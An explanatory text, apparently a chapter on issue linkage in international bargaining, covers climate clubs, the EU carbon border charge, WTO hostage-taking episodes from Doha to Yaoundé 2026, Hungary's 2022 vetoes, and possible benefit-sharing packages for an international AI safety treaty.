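In the 1990s, the economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco proposed tying an environmental agreement to a benefit that members can keep from outsiders, such as the results of joint research. Suppose a country's emission cuts cost it 2 units more than it gains from them, and the research is worth 3 units. The country would stay out of an agreement on emissions alone but would join the combined one, for a net gain of 1 unit.

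A country whose cuts cost it 4 would stay out of both agreements. If three of ten countries are in that position, linking raises membership of the emissions agreement from zero to seven but lowers membership of the research agreement from ten to seven. Carraro and Marchiori (2003) examine this trade-off in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* by asking when countries would vote to link the issues. The answer depends on how much the research suffers when fewer countries take part, and a designer who counts only the new members of the emissions agreement will miss that loss.

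Nordhaus's climate club links a carbon price to market access instead of research. In 2015 he tested it in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Members would set a minimum carbon price at home and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no region had reason to join. At the two lower prices, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all regions. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff left the club well short of full membership.

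Enforcing a higher carbon price takes much larger penalties because countries make the cheapest emissions cuts first. In a simple model, doubling the carbon price doubles both the cuts and their average cost, so the total cost rises about fourfold, while the damage from a given tariff stays the same.

Nordhaus chose a uniform tariff, even though it would fall on shoes as heavily as on steel, because much of a country's pollution comes from things it doesn't export, such as electricity for its own homes. A charge based only on the carbon in traded goods would therefore give most countries too little reason to join. Small tariffs can also benefit large importers by pushing down the prices foreign suppliers receive, so members might not lose anything by imposing them.

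The model's predictions depend on outsiders accepting the tariff without retaliating. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law so that the club's tariffs would be legal and retaliation would not. They haven't done so, and if China or the United States stayed out and retaliated, the tariff could cost the members more than it brought them. The club is also difficult to start. Unless the first few members have very large markets, the tariff will put little pressure on outsiders until many more countries join.

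### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union's carbon border charge is the closest existing thing to a climate club, though the EU designed it mainly to stop production from moving to countries with weaker climate rules. Since 1 January 2026 it has covered imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027, at a price based on the EU's carbon market.

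The charge starts low because EU factories still get many of their emission permits free. Suppose making a tonne of steel abroad releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU's benchmark for free permits is 1.5 tonnes, and a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide costs €80. In 2026 importers can subtract 97.5 percent of the benchmark, so they pay for about 0.54 tonnes, or €43. When the free permits end in 2034, they will pay for all 2 tonnes, or €160.

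Importers can deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid at home. This gives a foreign government a reason to tax carbon itself, because otherwise the EU collects the money. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland are exempt because they take part in the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it. Elsewhere the charge depends on the product's emissions, not on whether the country has joined an agreement. Importers therefore pay little on steel from a clean plant in a country with no climate policy, and a country that sells the EU no steel, cement or similar goods faces no pressure.

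Several trading partners expanded carbon pricing as the EU's carbon border charge approached. In 2025, China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Turkey passed a law to create its own. Both had other reasons, including their own climate targets, but the sectors China added closely match those the EU charge covers.

Others have resisted. Russia filed a complaint at the WTO in May 2025. India calls the charge an unfair trade barrier and sought relief in trade talks with the EU. When the talks concluded in January 2026, India had no exemption, but the EU had promised it any flexibility given to other countries. The EU had already promised the United States in August 2025 to work on more flexibility for American exporters. Large partners can evidently bargain over the charge, and each special arrangement would make it harder for the EU to refuse the next.

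### Whether governments use the penalties

Critics of trade penalties object that a tariff hurts buyers in the country that imposes it, so governments threaten such penalties more often than they use them. A related weakness in the theory is that both sides would usually do better to forgive a breach and start again, and a state that expects this has less to fear if it cheats. Limão acknowledges the problem but expects it to weaken linked and separate agreements alike.

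Linking issues can make a penalty less harmful to the side that imposes it. In 2000 the WTO allowed Ecuador, which had won a case over European restrictions on bananas, to suspend its protection of European intellectual property. Taxing European goods would have hurt Ecuador's own economy more. Ecuador never used the permission. Brazil prepared to do something similar to American patents and copyrights in 2010, and the United States responded with the payments over cotton. A penalty may therefore go unused either because the threat was empty or because it worked.

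Labour terms in trade agreements give the objection better support. American and Guatemalan unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala was breaking the labour chapter of its trade agreement with the United States. In 2017, an arbitration panel accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour law at several workplaces but found that the United States had not proved the effect on trade that the agreement required. Guatemala therefore paid no penalty. Brandi and Morin (2023), in *Trade and the Environment*, cite the case as a reason to doubt that sanctions are the best approach.

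The EU traditionally relied on talks and expert panels, without the threat of sanctions. In January 2021 a panel found that South Korea was not respecting workers' freedom of association, and South Korea ratified three international labour conventions that April. Its government had already been preparing to ratify them, and the people Brandi and Morin interviewed disagreed about how much the ruling helped. The EU has since accepted trade sanctions as a last resort for serious violations.

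Many of the terms could never lead to a penalty. Conconi reports that Henrik Horn and colleagues compared 14 EU and 14 American trade agreements. The EU agreements contained almost four times as many commitments on subjects outside the WTO's mandate as the American ones, but many of these commitments were not legally enforceable.

The EU sometimes withdraws the lower tariffs it grants to developing countries. It removed Sri Lanka's extra tariff cuts in 2010 over human rights and restored them in 2017, after a change of government and some reforms. In 2020 it withdrew the lower tariffs for about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, but Cambodia's government didn't restore the opposition party it had banned. A ruling party that fears losing power has a very large d, and a tariff on clothing and shoes is unlikely to outweigh it.

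The average effect of linked terms is hard to establish because countries choose which terms to accept. Brandi and Morin find that trade agreements with democratic members contain about six times as many environmental provisions as those with autocracies, and that countries with better environmental records include more of them. Such countries might have protected their forests anyway. The research they review finds that both sanctions and cooperation can work, and they recommend using the two together.

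Penalties on single companies or shipments have been easier to use. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets Washington withhold tariff benefits from one factory that denies its workers their rights. In the first case, in 2021, workers at a General Motors plant in Silao, Mexico, voted out a contract negotiated by an entrenched union and later elected an independent union. The United States had used the procedure more than 30 times by early 2025. Under its agreement with Peru, it also blocked timber from a single exporter in 2017 after inspectors found illegally cut wood, a kind of measure that costs American buyers very little.

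Indonesia's agreement with Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein goes further and works without anyone having to decide to punish a violation. Indonesian palm oil gets the lower tariff only if it meets standards on deforestation, draining peat and clearing land by fire. Swiss importers have to show a certificate for the oil they bring in. This method suits conditions on how a product is made, but not conditions on how a government treats its opponents, because those aren't tied to particular shipments.

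Conditions can also harm countries outside the agreement. Conconi describes a later model of Limão's in which a large country offers lower tariffs to a small one in return for better labour or environmental standards. The offer is worth more if other countries face high tariffs, so the large country has a reason to keep those tariffs high.

Somebody also has to find violations and persuade a government to act on them. In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Lee studied the positions of 32 American environmental groups on trade agreements from 2002 to 2023. Groups with extensive ties to international environmental organisations were more likely to support linking trade and the environment because, Lee argues, these ties give them information about breaches and allies who can press for enforcement. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which had such ties and worked against illegal logging, was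 more supportive of these deals. The Sierra Club, which has a large lobbying operation in Washington, remained reluctant to endorse the agreement with Peru, even though the agreement's environmental terms were covered by the same dispute procedure as its commercial ones.

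## Recognising hostage-taking and untying a stalled package

Many packages stall because one government refuses its consent. It may dislike the measure it is blocking, or it may have little against the measure but want something else. The test is whether it would accept the measure by itself. If it would, it is taking a hostage by withholding consent to extract a concession on another issue. If it would not, it is asking for compensation, as Japan was when Sato wanted Okinawa in return for limits on textiles.

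Suppose a measure is worth +10 to the other members together and +1 to state H. H refuses to sign unless the others make a concession that is worth 3 to H and takes 4 from them. H would lose its own gain of 1 by carrying out this threat, so the others have good reason to doubt it and refuse. If the measure were worth −2 to H, the same demand would be a request for compensation. If the others refused, the measure would fail, and both sides would lose a deal worth 6 to the others and 1 to H.

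A hostage-taker might still carry out its threat so that the others believe it next time. The test also doesn't show who is in the right. A state with a real loss can demand far more than the loss is worth, and a hostage-taker may be trying to get others to keep an old promise.

### Why the test is hard to apply

A hostage-taker can bluff about its losses like any other negotiator, but its record can help show how much the measure matters to it. If H accepted the same text a year ago, or signed something similar elsewhere, its complaint is less believable. The other parties can also offer to fix the problem H complains about and see whether it drops its objection.

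Some objections fit neither answer. A government may accept what a measure contains but fear the precedent, or accept two years of it and refuse five. It may also have agreed to the measure as half of an earlier bargain and still be waiting for the other half, in which case it never agreed to the measure "by itself".

Weaker states often defend hostage-taking openly. Unlike large economies, which can withhold market access or aid, they usually have only their consent to withhold. Large members also have more say over which subjects come up for decision, so a poor country that waits for its own issue to reach the agenda may wait for decades. This is a fair argument about power, but a veto aimed at Washington can also hold up something that Bangladesh or Chad needs.

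### One veto among 166

The WTO has 166 members and decides almost everything by consensus. If each member independently accepted a proposal with probability 0.99, all of them would accept it with probability 0.99¹⁶⁶, or about 19 percent. For the 23 countries that founded the GATT, the probability would have been 79 percent. For all 166 members to have an even chance of agreeing, each would have to accept with a probability of about 0.996.

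Many real members negotiate in groups and take their position from the group, so their decisions aren't independent. If the membership acted as 20 independent blocs, each accepting with probability 0.99, the chance of consensus would be 82 percent. Negotiators also rewrite a draft until most objections disappear, and a small delegation seldom wants to be the last one objecting.

But members also choose their objections strategically. The more the others want a measure, the more a state can demand in return for its consent, so a popular proposal may attract vetoes that a minor one would not. A state can also stay silent while another state's veto blocks a measure, and object only once that veto is lifted. The 19 percent figure is therefore not a forecast of how often the WTO will agree, but it does show how quickly consensus becomes harder to reach as an organisation grows, even when almost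 all members are almost always willing to agree.

### The Doha Round breaks down

In July 2008 ministers from a few dozen WTO members met in Geneva to settle the main terms of the Doha Round. After nine days the director-general, Pascal Lamy, reported that they had converged on 18 of 20 topics. The talks collapsed over the nineteenth, a safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm tariffs when imports surged. India, with China's support, wanted to be able to use it after fairly small surges. The United States feared that this would block ordinary growth in trade. The ministers never reached the twentieth topic, cotton.

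India objected to the terms of the safeguard, the subject under discussion, because it wanted to protect its farmers, so this was not hostage-taking. The 18 settled topics stalled too because, under the single undertaking, they could not take effect without the other two.

Economists and political scientists disagree about why the round failed, and *The Doha Round Impasse* (Evenett, 2013) surveys their explanations. Wolfe blamed the July breakdown on too little time to prepare ministers for hard decisions. Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott called the single undertaking the round's "fatal flaw", and thought rich countries had lost interest because talks on services were slow. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger noted that rich countries already had low industrial tariffs and were running out of things to offer.

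Evenett's own explanation is that the zone of agreement disappeared during the talks. In his model, an industrialised "North" and a developing "South" each need enough support at home to ratify a deal, and exporters provide that support only if the other side cuts its tariffs enough. Exports grew fast before 2007 without any deal, which improved the no-agreement outcome and increased the tariff cuts each side needed from the other to ratify. Meanwhile, the round's principles allowed developing countries to make smaller cuts than rich countries.

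WTO members made this worse by negotiating over bound tariffs, the legal ceilings, which can be well above the tariffs they actually charge. Suppose a country with a 30 percent ceiling has already lowered its actual tariff to 10 percent on its own initiative, and now offers to halve the ceiling to 15. The concession looks large, but a foreign exporter still pays 10 percent and has no reason to lobby for the deal. Developing countries that had opened their markets voluntarily therefore found it harder to get concessions in return for further cuts.

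Wolfe's explanation fits the nine days in Geneva, but ministers had seven more years to prepare and still did not agree. Evenett's better explains why the failure lasted so long. It explains less well how the ministers agreed on 18 topics, unless they did so because they expected the nineteenth to fail.

Wilkinson (2017) recounts in *Back to the future* that members finally "parked" the round at a conference in Nairobi in December 2015. They opened the way for smaller groups to negotiate on single issues, and in exchange developing countries obtained a promise that any new attempt at a deal among all members would first have to revisit the Doha mandate.

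### India's hold on the Bali package

Before that, members had rescued part of the round. In Bali in December 2013, they used the Doha mandate's exception for early agreements to adopt a package of ten decisions. The largest was the Trade Facilitation Agreement, a set of rules to speed goods through customs.

In return for its agreement in Bali, India wanted protection for its food programme. The government buys grain from farmers at fixed prices and distributes it to the poor. According to the Lowy Institute, about 813 million Indians now receive five kilograms a month free. WTO rules generally limit trade-distorting farm support in developing countries to 10 percent of the value of production, and support through fixed-price purchases can exceed that. The Bali package included a "peace clause", under which members would not bring legal cases against existing programmes of this kind while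 they negotiated a permanent solution, which they aimed to reach by 2017.

Members then had until 31 July 2014 to adopt the legal text adding the customs agreement to the WTO's rules. India, which had elected a new government in May, refused. This looked like clear hostage-taking, because India had accepted the same agreement less than eight months earlier and had not changed its mind about customs procedures.

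India replied that it had accepted customs reform as half of a package. Talks on food stocks had barely moved, and once the customs agreement was in force, the countries that wanted it would have little reason to finish the other half. The peace clause was also unclear about what would happen if members missed their 2017 target.

In November, India and the United States agreed that the peace clause would continue until members adopted a permanent solution. The WTO's General Council, which acts for ministers between conferences, approved that decision and the customs text on 27 November. The customs agreement came into force in February 2017.

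The hold delayed the customs agreement by about four months and gave India a protection with no end date. It probably worked because India made a modest request within the same package, and because the United States wanted the customs agreement and could provide the clarification without conceding much. The hold did not produce the permanent solution. In November 2026 the chair of the farm talks was still arranging a session on public food stocks for the following January, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

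### What each side tied together in Yaoundé

When WTO members met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 March 2026, the one decision they could not postpone was whether to extend their moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded books and software. The moratorium dated from 1998, and members had renewed it repeatedly, usually for about two years, without agreeing what it covered. The United States wanted to make it permanent, while some developing countries wanted to keep the option of taxing a growing part of their imports. ThePrint reports estimates that the ban costs developing countries about $10 billion a year in revenue, including more than $500 million for India.

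A second moratorium, under which members had agreed not to bring "non-violation" complaints over intellectual property, was due to expire at the same time. In such a complaint, which WTO rules allow, a government argues that another member has deprived it of a benefit it expected, even though that member broke no rule. The United States disliked the moratorium, but developing countries valued it because it made policies such as limits on drug prices safer to adopt.

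IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* reports that some developing countries linked the two moratoria early in the conference, so that a longer ban on digital duties would bring an equally long ban on the complaints. Members had also worked out a plan for talks on reforming the WTO, but they could adopt it only if they agreed on digital duties.

The evidence for the other links is less certain. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, reports that Brazil wanted progress on agriculture in return for supporting the moratorium. It also reports that on 27 March India offered not to block a two-year extension in return for keeping an investment agreement out of the WTO's rules, and possibly for other concessions. *MC14* (Kanth, 2026) cites unnamed participants who said Washington had offered to renew its trade preferences for Africa only if African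 governments backed a permanent ban. Most of those governments responded by proposing four years for both the preferences and the ban.

| Who made the link | What it held back | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| United States (by participants' accounts) | The reform plan | A permanent or very long ban on digital duties |
| Brazil | A longer ban on digital duties | Progress on farm trade |
| India | A two-year extension of the ban | No investment agreement in the WTO's rules |
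| Colombia, Bangladesh and India | Any extension of the ban | An extension of the ban on intellectual property complaints |
| United States (by participants' accounts) | Trade preferences for Africa | African support for a permanent ban |

Negotiators spent the last day on the length of the moratorium. Le Poidevin (2026), in *WTO suffers fresh blow after reform push hits wall in Cameroon*, reports that Brazil first proposed two years and the United States a permanent ban. Diplomats drafted a compromise of four years plus a one-year buffer. Brazil countered with four years and a review halfway through, but this did not get enough support. (Kanth's sources say that Brazil never went beyond two years.) The conference broke up in the early hours of 30 March, and both moratoria lapsed. Members sent the reform plan back to Geneva, along with a decision to extend special trade treatment for countries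 that leave the "least developed" category.

### The American, Brazilian and Indian accounts

The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members supported. In *WTO General Council Meeting*, Barloon (2026), the American ambassador, adds that the United States had dropped its demand for a permanent ban and agreed to an equally long moratorium on intellectual property complaints, which it considered harmful.

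Brazil objected to the length. It argued that five years broke with the practice of two-year renewals, that nobody had defined "electronic transmission", and that a long ban would limit what developing countries could do about digital trade (Goh, 2026, *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*). A Brazilian diplomat told Le Poidevin that "the U.S. wanted the sky". Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had listed distortions in farm trade among its aims for the conference, but had not tied them to digital duties.

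In its account in India Shipping News' *The 14th Ministerial Conference of the WTO concluded on March 30, 2026* (2026), India presents itself as a constructive party on the moratorium and does not mention the reported offer of 27 March. On investment, India said members should settle general safeguards for agreements among only some members before adding any such agreement.

Brazil's conduct gives a mixed result on the test. It would have accepted two years by itself, and its reasons for refusing five concerned the moratorium, which suggests a real objection. But the final draft, as the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives describes it, set five years with a review after four, which is close to four years with a review. Since Brazil walked away over so small a gap, it may have wanted something else. Keith Rockwell, a former WTO director, told Le Poidevin that Brazil was using the moratorium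 to get concessions on agriculture. He thought this failed because the Americans no longer felt responsible for the system and would not "take a hit" to save it.

The American position on reform fits the definition of hostage-taking better, if Goh's account is right. Goh relies on unnamed participants and writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group usually critical of Washington. But in March the US Trade Representative's office itself described the reform agenda as "U.S.-driven" and endorsed by all members, which suggests that Washington could have accepted it as a standalone deal. By May, Barloon was calling the reform work programme "flawed" and saying that adopting it would do harm. Washington may have changed its mind in those five weeks, or may never have much wanted the plan.

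In either case, the threat had little effect on Brazil. Holding a measure back works only if the state that must make a concession to release it wants the measure badly enough. Brazil could do without the American version of reform, and the United States had already obtained promises on digital duties from most of its large trading partners. The poorest countries lost a decision they wanted because of a dispute in which they had little part.

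Poor organisation may have contributed. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) quotes a later paper in which Cameroon, the host, says most ministers leave after about two days, before decision-making begins. Still, Brazil and the United States negotiated for hours on the last day, so a shortage of ministers probably wasn't the main obstacle.

Members had not repaired the damage by the end of the year. In May, 19 of them, including the United States, promised to keep the ban on digital duties among themselves, according to the WTO's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum from MC14* (2026). The head of the International Chamber of Commerce welcomed this as a stopgap but no substitute for a WTO-wide ban, The Nation Thailand reported. The General Council took no decision on the moratorium or on reform at its October meeting, according to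 Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. On 30 November, Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala told members that they had not yet resumed substantive negotiations in any area. Ministers are due to meet again in 2028.

### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has been stuck for much longer. Its 65 members also work by consensus and have not completed a treaty there since negotiating the nuclear test ban in 1996. Four subjects have dominated the agenda: a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, nuclear disarmament, weapons in space, and guarantees to states without nuclear weapons.

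Around 2000, China would not begin talks on fissile material without talks on weapons in space, and the United States would not negotiate about space. This looked like hostage-taking, because China had supported a fissile material ban in principle. But the two issues were also linked in substance, as missiles and missile defences were in 1972. If the United States built missile defences that relied on space, China might need more warheads, and therefore more fissile material.

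China relaxed its demand in 2003, and in May 2009 the members adopted a work programme that included fissile material negotiations. Pakistan then prevented it from starting. Pakistan objected to the ban itself, which would have stopped new production while India kept a larger existing stock. The quarrel over space had allowed Pakistan to avoid explaining this for years. Loosening a link may therefore be useful even if it produces no agreement, because the others learn who really objects and why.

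### Hungary's vetoes in 2022

In the European Union, a single government can veto decisions on tax and on some parts of the budget. In June 2022 Hungary blocked a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinational companies. The OECD, which had brokered the global deal behind the tax, had estimated that such a tax would raise about $150 billion a year worldwide. In December Hungary also blocked the EU's plan to lend Ukraine €18 billion for 2023.

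Hungary wanted money of its own at the time. The European Commission had proposed freezing €7.5 billion of its EU funds over corruption and the rule of law. Hungary also needed the other governments to approve its €5.8 billion recovery plan by the end of the year, or it would lose 70 percent of that money, about €4.1 billion.

On 12 December the governments settled everything together. Hungary lifted both vetoes, and the other governments approved its recovery plan and froze €6.3 billion instead of €7.5 billion. Hungary kept access to €1.2 billion and avoided losing the €4.1 billion, although the EU would not pay out the recovery money until Hungary met a list of conditions.

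Hungary had joined the global tax deal in October 2021, which suggests that it could accept the tax as a separate issue. It said that war and inflation had changed the case for the tax. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán denied blackmailing anyone over Ukraine and said Hungary would give its share of the aid directly. The timing makes the hostage explanation more convincing, but the EU had also linked Hungary's funds to the conduct of its courts and public contracts, so Hungary could say it was responding in kind.

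The other 26 governments also conceded less than they might have, because they had prepared to guarantee the Ukrainian loan without Hungary. Once they could do that, Hungary's veto on the loan gave it much less leverage. They had no similar way around its veto on the tax.

### Ways to untie a package

If a state has a genuine objection, the others can sometimes resolve it without splitting the package. The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement would simplify procedures for foreign investors and bind only the members that join. IISD's *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement* (2026) traces the growth of the group behind it from 70 members in 2017 to 128 in February 2026. Turkey dropped its objection on the first day of the Yaoundé meeting, leaving India as the only member opposed to adding the agreement to the WTO's rules.

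IELP Blog's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (2026) proposes that members adopt the investment facilitation agreement together with a declaration that it sets no precedent for other such agreements and that decisions still require consensus. The supporters would give up very little, and the offer would test India's position. If India refused even with the safeguards it had asked for, the others could reasonably suspect that it wanted something else, perhaps the permanent solution on food stocks that the Lowy Institute mentions as a possible condition for India's agreement. India blocked the same agreement at the 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi, after members had failed to agree on food stocks, according to The Wire's *Key Events at WTO*. But Third World Network notes that efforts to bring an investment agreement into the WTO have failed since 2003, so there may be no hidden motive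 behind India's resistance.

An early harvest like the Bali package still needs everyone's agreement, so it protects small states. It also helps show that the talks can produce something. The drawback is that the remaining talks lose supporters. Wolfe suspected this had happened after the WTO's separate agreements of the 1990s, and India tried to prevent it with its hold in 2014.

In a critical-mass deal, a large enough group of countries goes ahead without the rest and extends the benefits to everyone. The 1996 Information Technology Agreement took effect once its participants accounted for about 90 percent of world trade in the products it covered, and they cut their tariffs on imports from all WTO members. Outsiders had no reason to block the deal, since they gained market access and gave up nothing. But the participants had to tolerate free riders, which is much easier when outsiders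 account for a tenth of the trade than when a large exporter stays out. A critical-mass deal on farm subsidies would achieve little without India or the United States.

A plurilateral agreement binds and benefits only the members that join it, which prevents free riding. But WTO rules require consensus to add one to the rulebook, so a state that does not want to join can still stop the others from adding it.

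The participants in an agreement on electronic commerce tried to get round this. In Yaoundé, 66 members (later 67) announced interim arrangements to bring the agreement into force among themselves while they kept trying to have it included in the WTO's rules. The agreement takes effect after 45 of them have accepted it, and it permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between them. They planned to set up their own committee and asked the director-general to hold the documents of acceptance.

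By July they were facing objections. India and Pakistan asked what authority the group had to use the WTO's staff and director-general without the other members' consent. The United States and Brazil, which had been on opposite sides in Yaoundé, also questioned the arrangement's status, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Okonjo-Iweala defended her role as lawful. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States criticised it again in October and the EU supported her. The group can start without India's consent, but its members probably can't use the WTO's dispute system against one another, and they haven't yet defined replacement procedures.

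An opt-out lets a body adopt a measure while a state that dislikes it stays exempt. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by a three-quarters majority to end commercial whaling, but under its rules a member that objected in time was not bound. Norway objected, and it has hunted whales commercially since 1993. Opt-outs suit measures that still work when a few states are exempt, but they are a poor choice when the state most likely to opt out is the one whose restraint the others need.

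Majority voting removes the veto. The WTO's founding agreement allows it for many decisions if members can't reach consensus, but they have hardly ever used it. They fear losing the next vote and, like state C in the vote-trading examples, bearing the losses from other members' deals. An outvoted state may also refuse to comply. In 2015 EU governments voted to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among member states, over the objections of Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania. Hungary took in none of them. The EU's court ruled in 2020 that Hungary had broken the law, but the scheme had already expired.

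When the other parties can apply a package of rules without the holdout, a plurilateral agreement is often the best choice, though the group should settle how to handle disputes before it starts. When the holdout's own conduct is the problem, none of these methods helps much, and the others will probably have to offer it something in return for its consent or go without.

### What untying gives away

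Wilkinson argues that untying favours stronger countries. Under the single undertaking, developing countries could refuse new rules on subjects that rich countries cared about until old grievances over farming and textiles were also discussed. If rich countries can make separate agreements on investment or digital trade, they no longer need to offer anything on cotton. He expected few developing countries to join these agreements, so most would also lose their say over future rules.

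The second part of this prediction has not held up very well for investment. Most WTO members, many of them developing countries, have joined the investment agreement. The African, Caribbean and Pacific group still criticises plurilateral agreements in its papers on WTO reform, yet two-thirds of its members have joined this one, as Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out. India's veto now blocks an agreement that these countries want.

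The first part is harder to dismiss. Farm talks have produced little since members set the Doha Round aside in 2015, and rich countries have pursued their other interests elsewhere. But the farm talks had already been stuck for years while the package was still tied. A veto gives leverage only while the others value what it blocks, and over fourteen years they had plenty of time to find alternatives, as happened to Brazil within four days in Yaoundé.

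A state that unties a package can try to get something in return. Gorbachev separated intermediate missiles from his package in 1987 and got nothing on space defences. India released the customs agreement in 2014 only after the other members had extended the peace clause indefinitely. That clause is a stopgap, like the annual payments in the high seas agreement, and it makes a permanent solution somewhat less urgent because it protects India's food programme until members agree on one. West African cotton growers, who have waited just as long for cuts in rich countries' subsidies, have no comparable protection.

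## What a package on AI safety could contain

Some states would give up far more than others under a treaty limiting the development of advanced AI. The United States and China would probably lose most, since their companies build nearly all the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues for such a treaty despite the drawbacks it describes, which include forgoing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and giving up the American lead. China would have to stop while it was still behind; the paper estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

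Most states have no frontier AI developer. A treaty might protect them from a disaster whether or not they joined, much as the ozone treaty did. Joining would bring inspections, limits on the computers they could own and perhaps the end of an industry they hoped to build. Suppose the extra safety is worth 5 to such a state and the burdens of membership take away 2. The state would do best to stay out while others join, unless the treaty would fail without it.

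How much more a package must offer depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and they expect leaders who took this seriously to accept a halt for its own sake. If so, the leading powers would need little compensation, because the outcome without an agreement would be so bad. But they concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was that worried in 2025. A government that thinks the danger is small or distant will focus mostly on the earnings it would lose under the treaty.

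### What each group has to trade

| Group | Could offer | Would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Access to its chips and models, money, limits on its own companies | Chinese restraint, foreign markets, help with enforcing export controls |
| China | Limits on its own companies, cheap models, training for foreign specialists | Advanced chips, a say in the rules, partners in the developing world |
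| States that make chips or chip equipment | Control over who can buy them, records of where they go | Customers, protection against retaliation |
| States that mainly use AI | Markets, minerals, sites and power for data centres, support for the rules | Affordable computing, skills, less dependence on foreign suppliers |

The states that make chips have a lot of leverage because so few companies can do the work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. But these states could lose sales under a treaty, because they would have to refuse some customers and a cap on the size of AI projects would reduce what the remaining customers bought.

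Large states that mainly use AI can bargain. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) give the example of India, the largest open market for the big technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI. They suggest that India might demand access to frontier systems and the means to develop its own. A small country without minerals or cheap electricity has little to bargain with other than its willingness to sign.

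Governments would also have to agree on which dangers the treaty covers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that Chinese regulators worry mainly about politically sensitive content, so proposals about AI escaping human control are unlikely to win their support. Joint measures against people who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons may have a better chance. Those measures would require each side to give up fairly little, so governments might be able to agree on them without linking them to other issues.

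### Three kinds of benefit-sharing

Much of what these groups could offer one another is benefit-sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divide it into three kinds:

- development resources, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods
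- access to finished AI systems, for example through lower prices in poorer countries
- financial proceeds, such as a share of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them

A benefit can be used to enforce an agreement if the giver can withdraw it, and to attract members if the giver can keep it from outsiders. The giver also has to consider whether the benefit would help the recipient build the kind of system the treaty is meant to prevent. Benefits differ considerably on these points, even within one of GovAI's three kinds.

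| Kind | Example | Can the giver withdraw it? | Can the giver exclude outsiders? | Does it help the recipient build dangerous systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Chips delivered to the recipient | Only by stopping new supplies | Yes, if other makers cooperate | Yes |
| Development resources | Computing rented from a foreign data centre | Yes, at once | Yes, if other owners cooperate | Yes, unless the owner monitors its use |
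| Development resources | Training and technical knowledge | No | Only at first | Often |
| Access to systems | Use of a model on its developer's servers | Yes, at once | Yes | Less, though users may misuse it |
| Access to systems | A model that anyone can download | No | No | Yes, because users can modify it |
| Financial proceeds | Yearly payments | Future payments only | Yes | Only indirectly |

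Clare, Manning and Dennis warn in a summary of the full report that sharing development resources could spread technology with military uses and slow research at the frontier. They think sharing access might be easier to arrange. Sharing money gives recipients the most freedom to choose what they need, but it is hard to set up and may leave them with no part in developing AI.

Access to a model on its developer's servers is close to ideal for enforcement. The giver can switch it off, outsiders can't get it without permission, and it is less dangerous than a shipment of chips. But a health ministry has good reason not to build its hospitals' systems around something a foreign government can switch off. If the service is worth 10 to the ministry, but the ministry sees a 40 percent chance of losing it early because of an unrelated dispute, it should value the offer at about 6. It would prefer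 chips or a downloaded model, which it could keep. Dennis and colleagues list coercion as one of five general problems with benefit-sharing. Clare and colleagues point out that a leading AI state may see the recipient's dependence as an advantage.

A package may also offer a benefit the recipient can already get. According to Clare and colleagues, people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models on their developers' servers is falling fast. A treaty can't reward members with access that outsiders can buy on ordinary terms unless suppliers first cut the outsiders off, which would make it linkage by threat. Access would be worth more as a reward if developers kept their best models off the market.

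### Proposals that tie safety to trade or chips

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an early version in 2023, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, if they regulated AI to a common standard. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggested that a state might have to apply both restrictions to be certified. Each new member would then increase the trade that states lost by staying outside, as happened with the Montreal Protocol.

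Withholding chips is more practical than the import ban, which would be very hard to enforce. The members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on a similar ban for goods made with CFCs, and customs officers would find it even harder to tell whether a company had used AI to design a shoe or write software.

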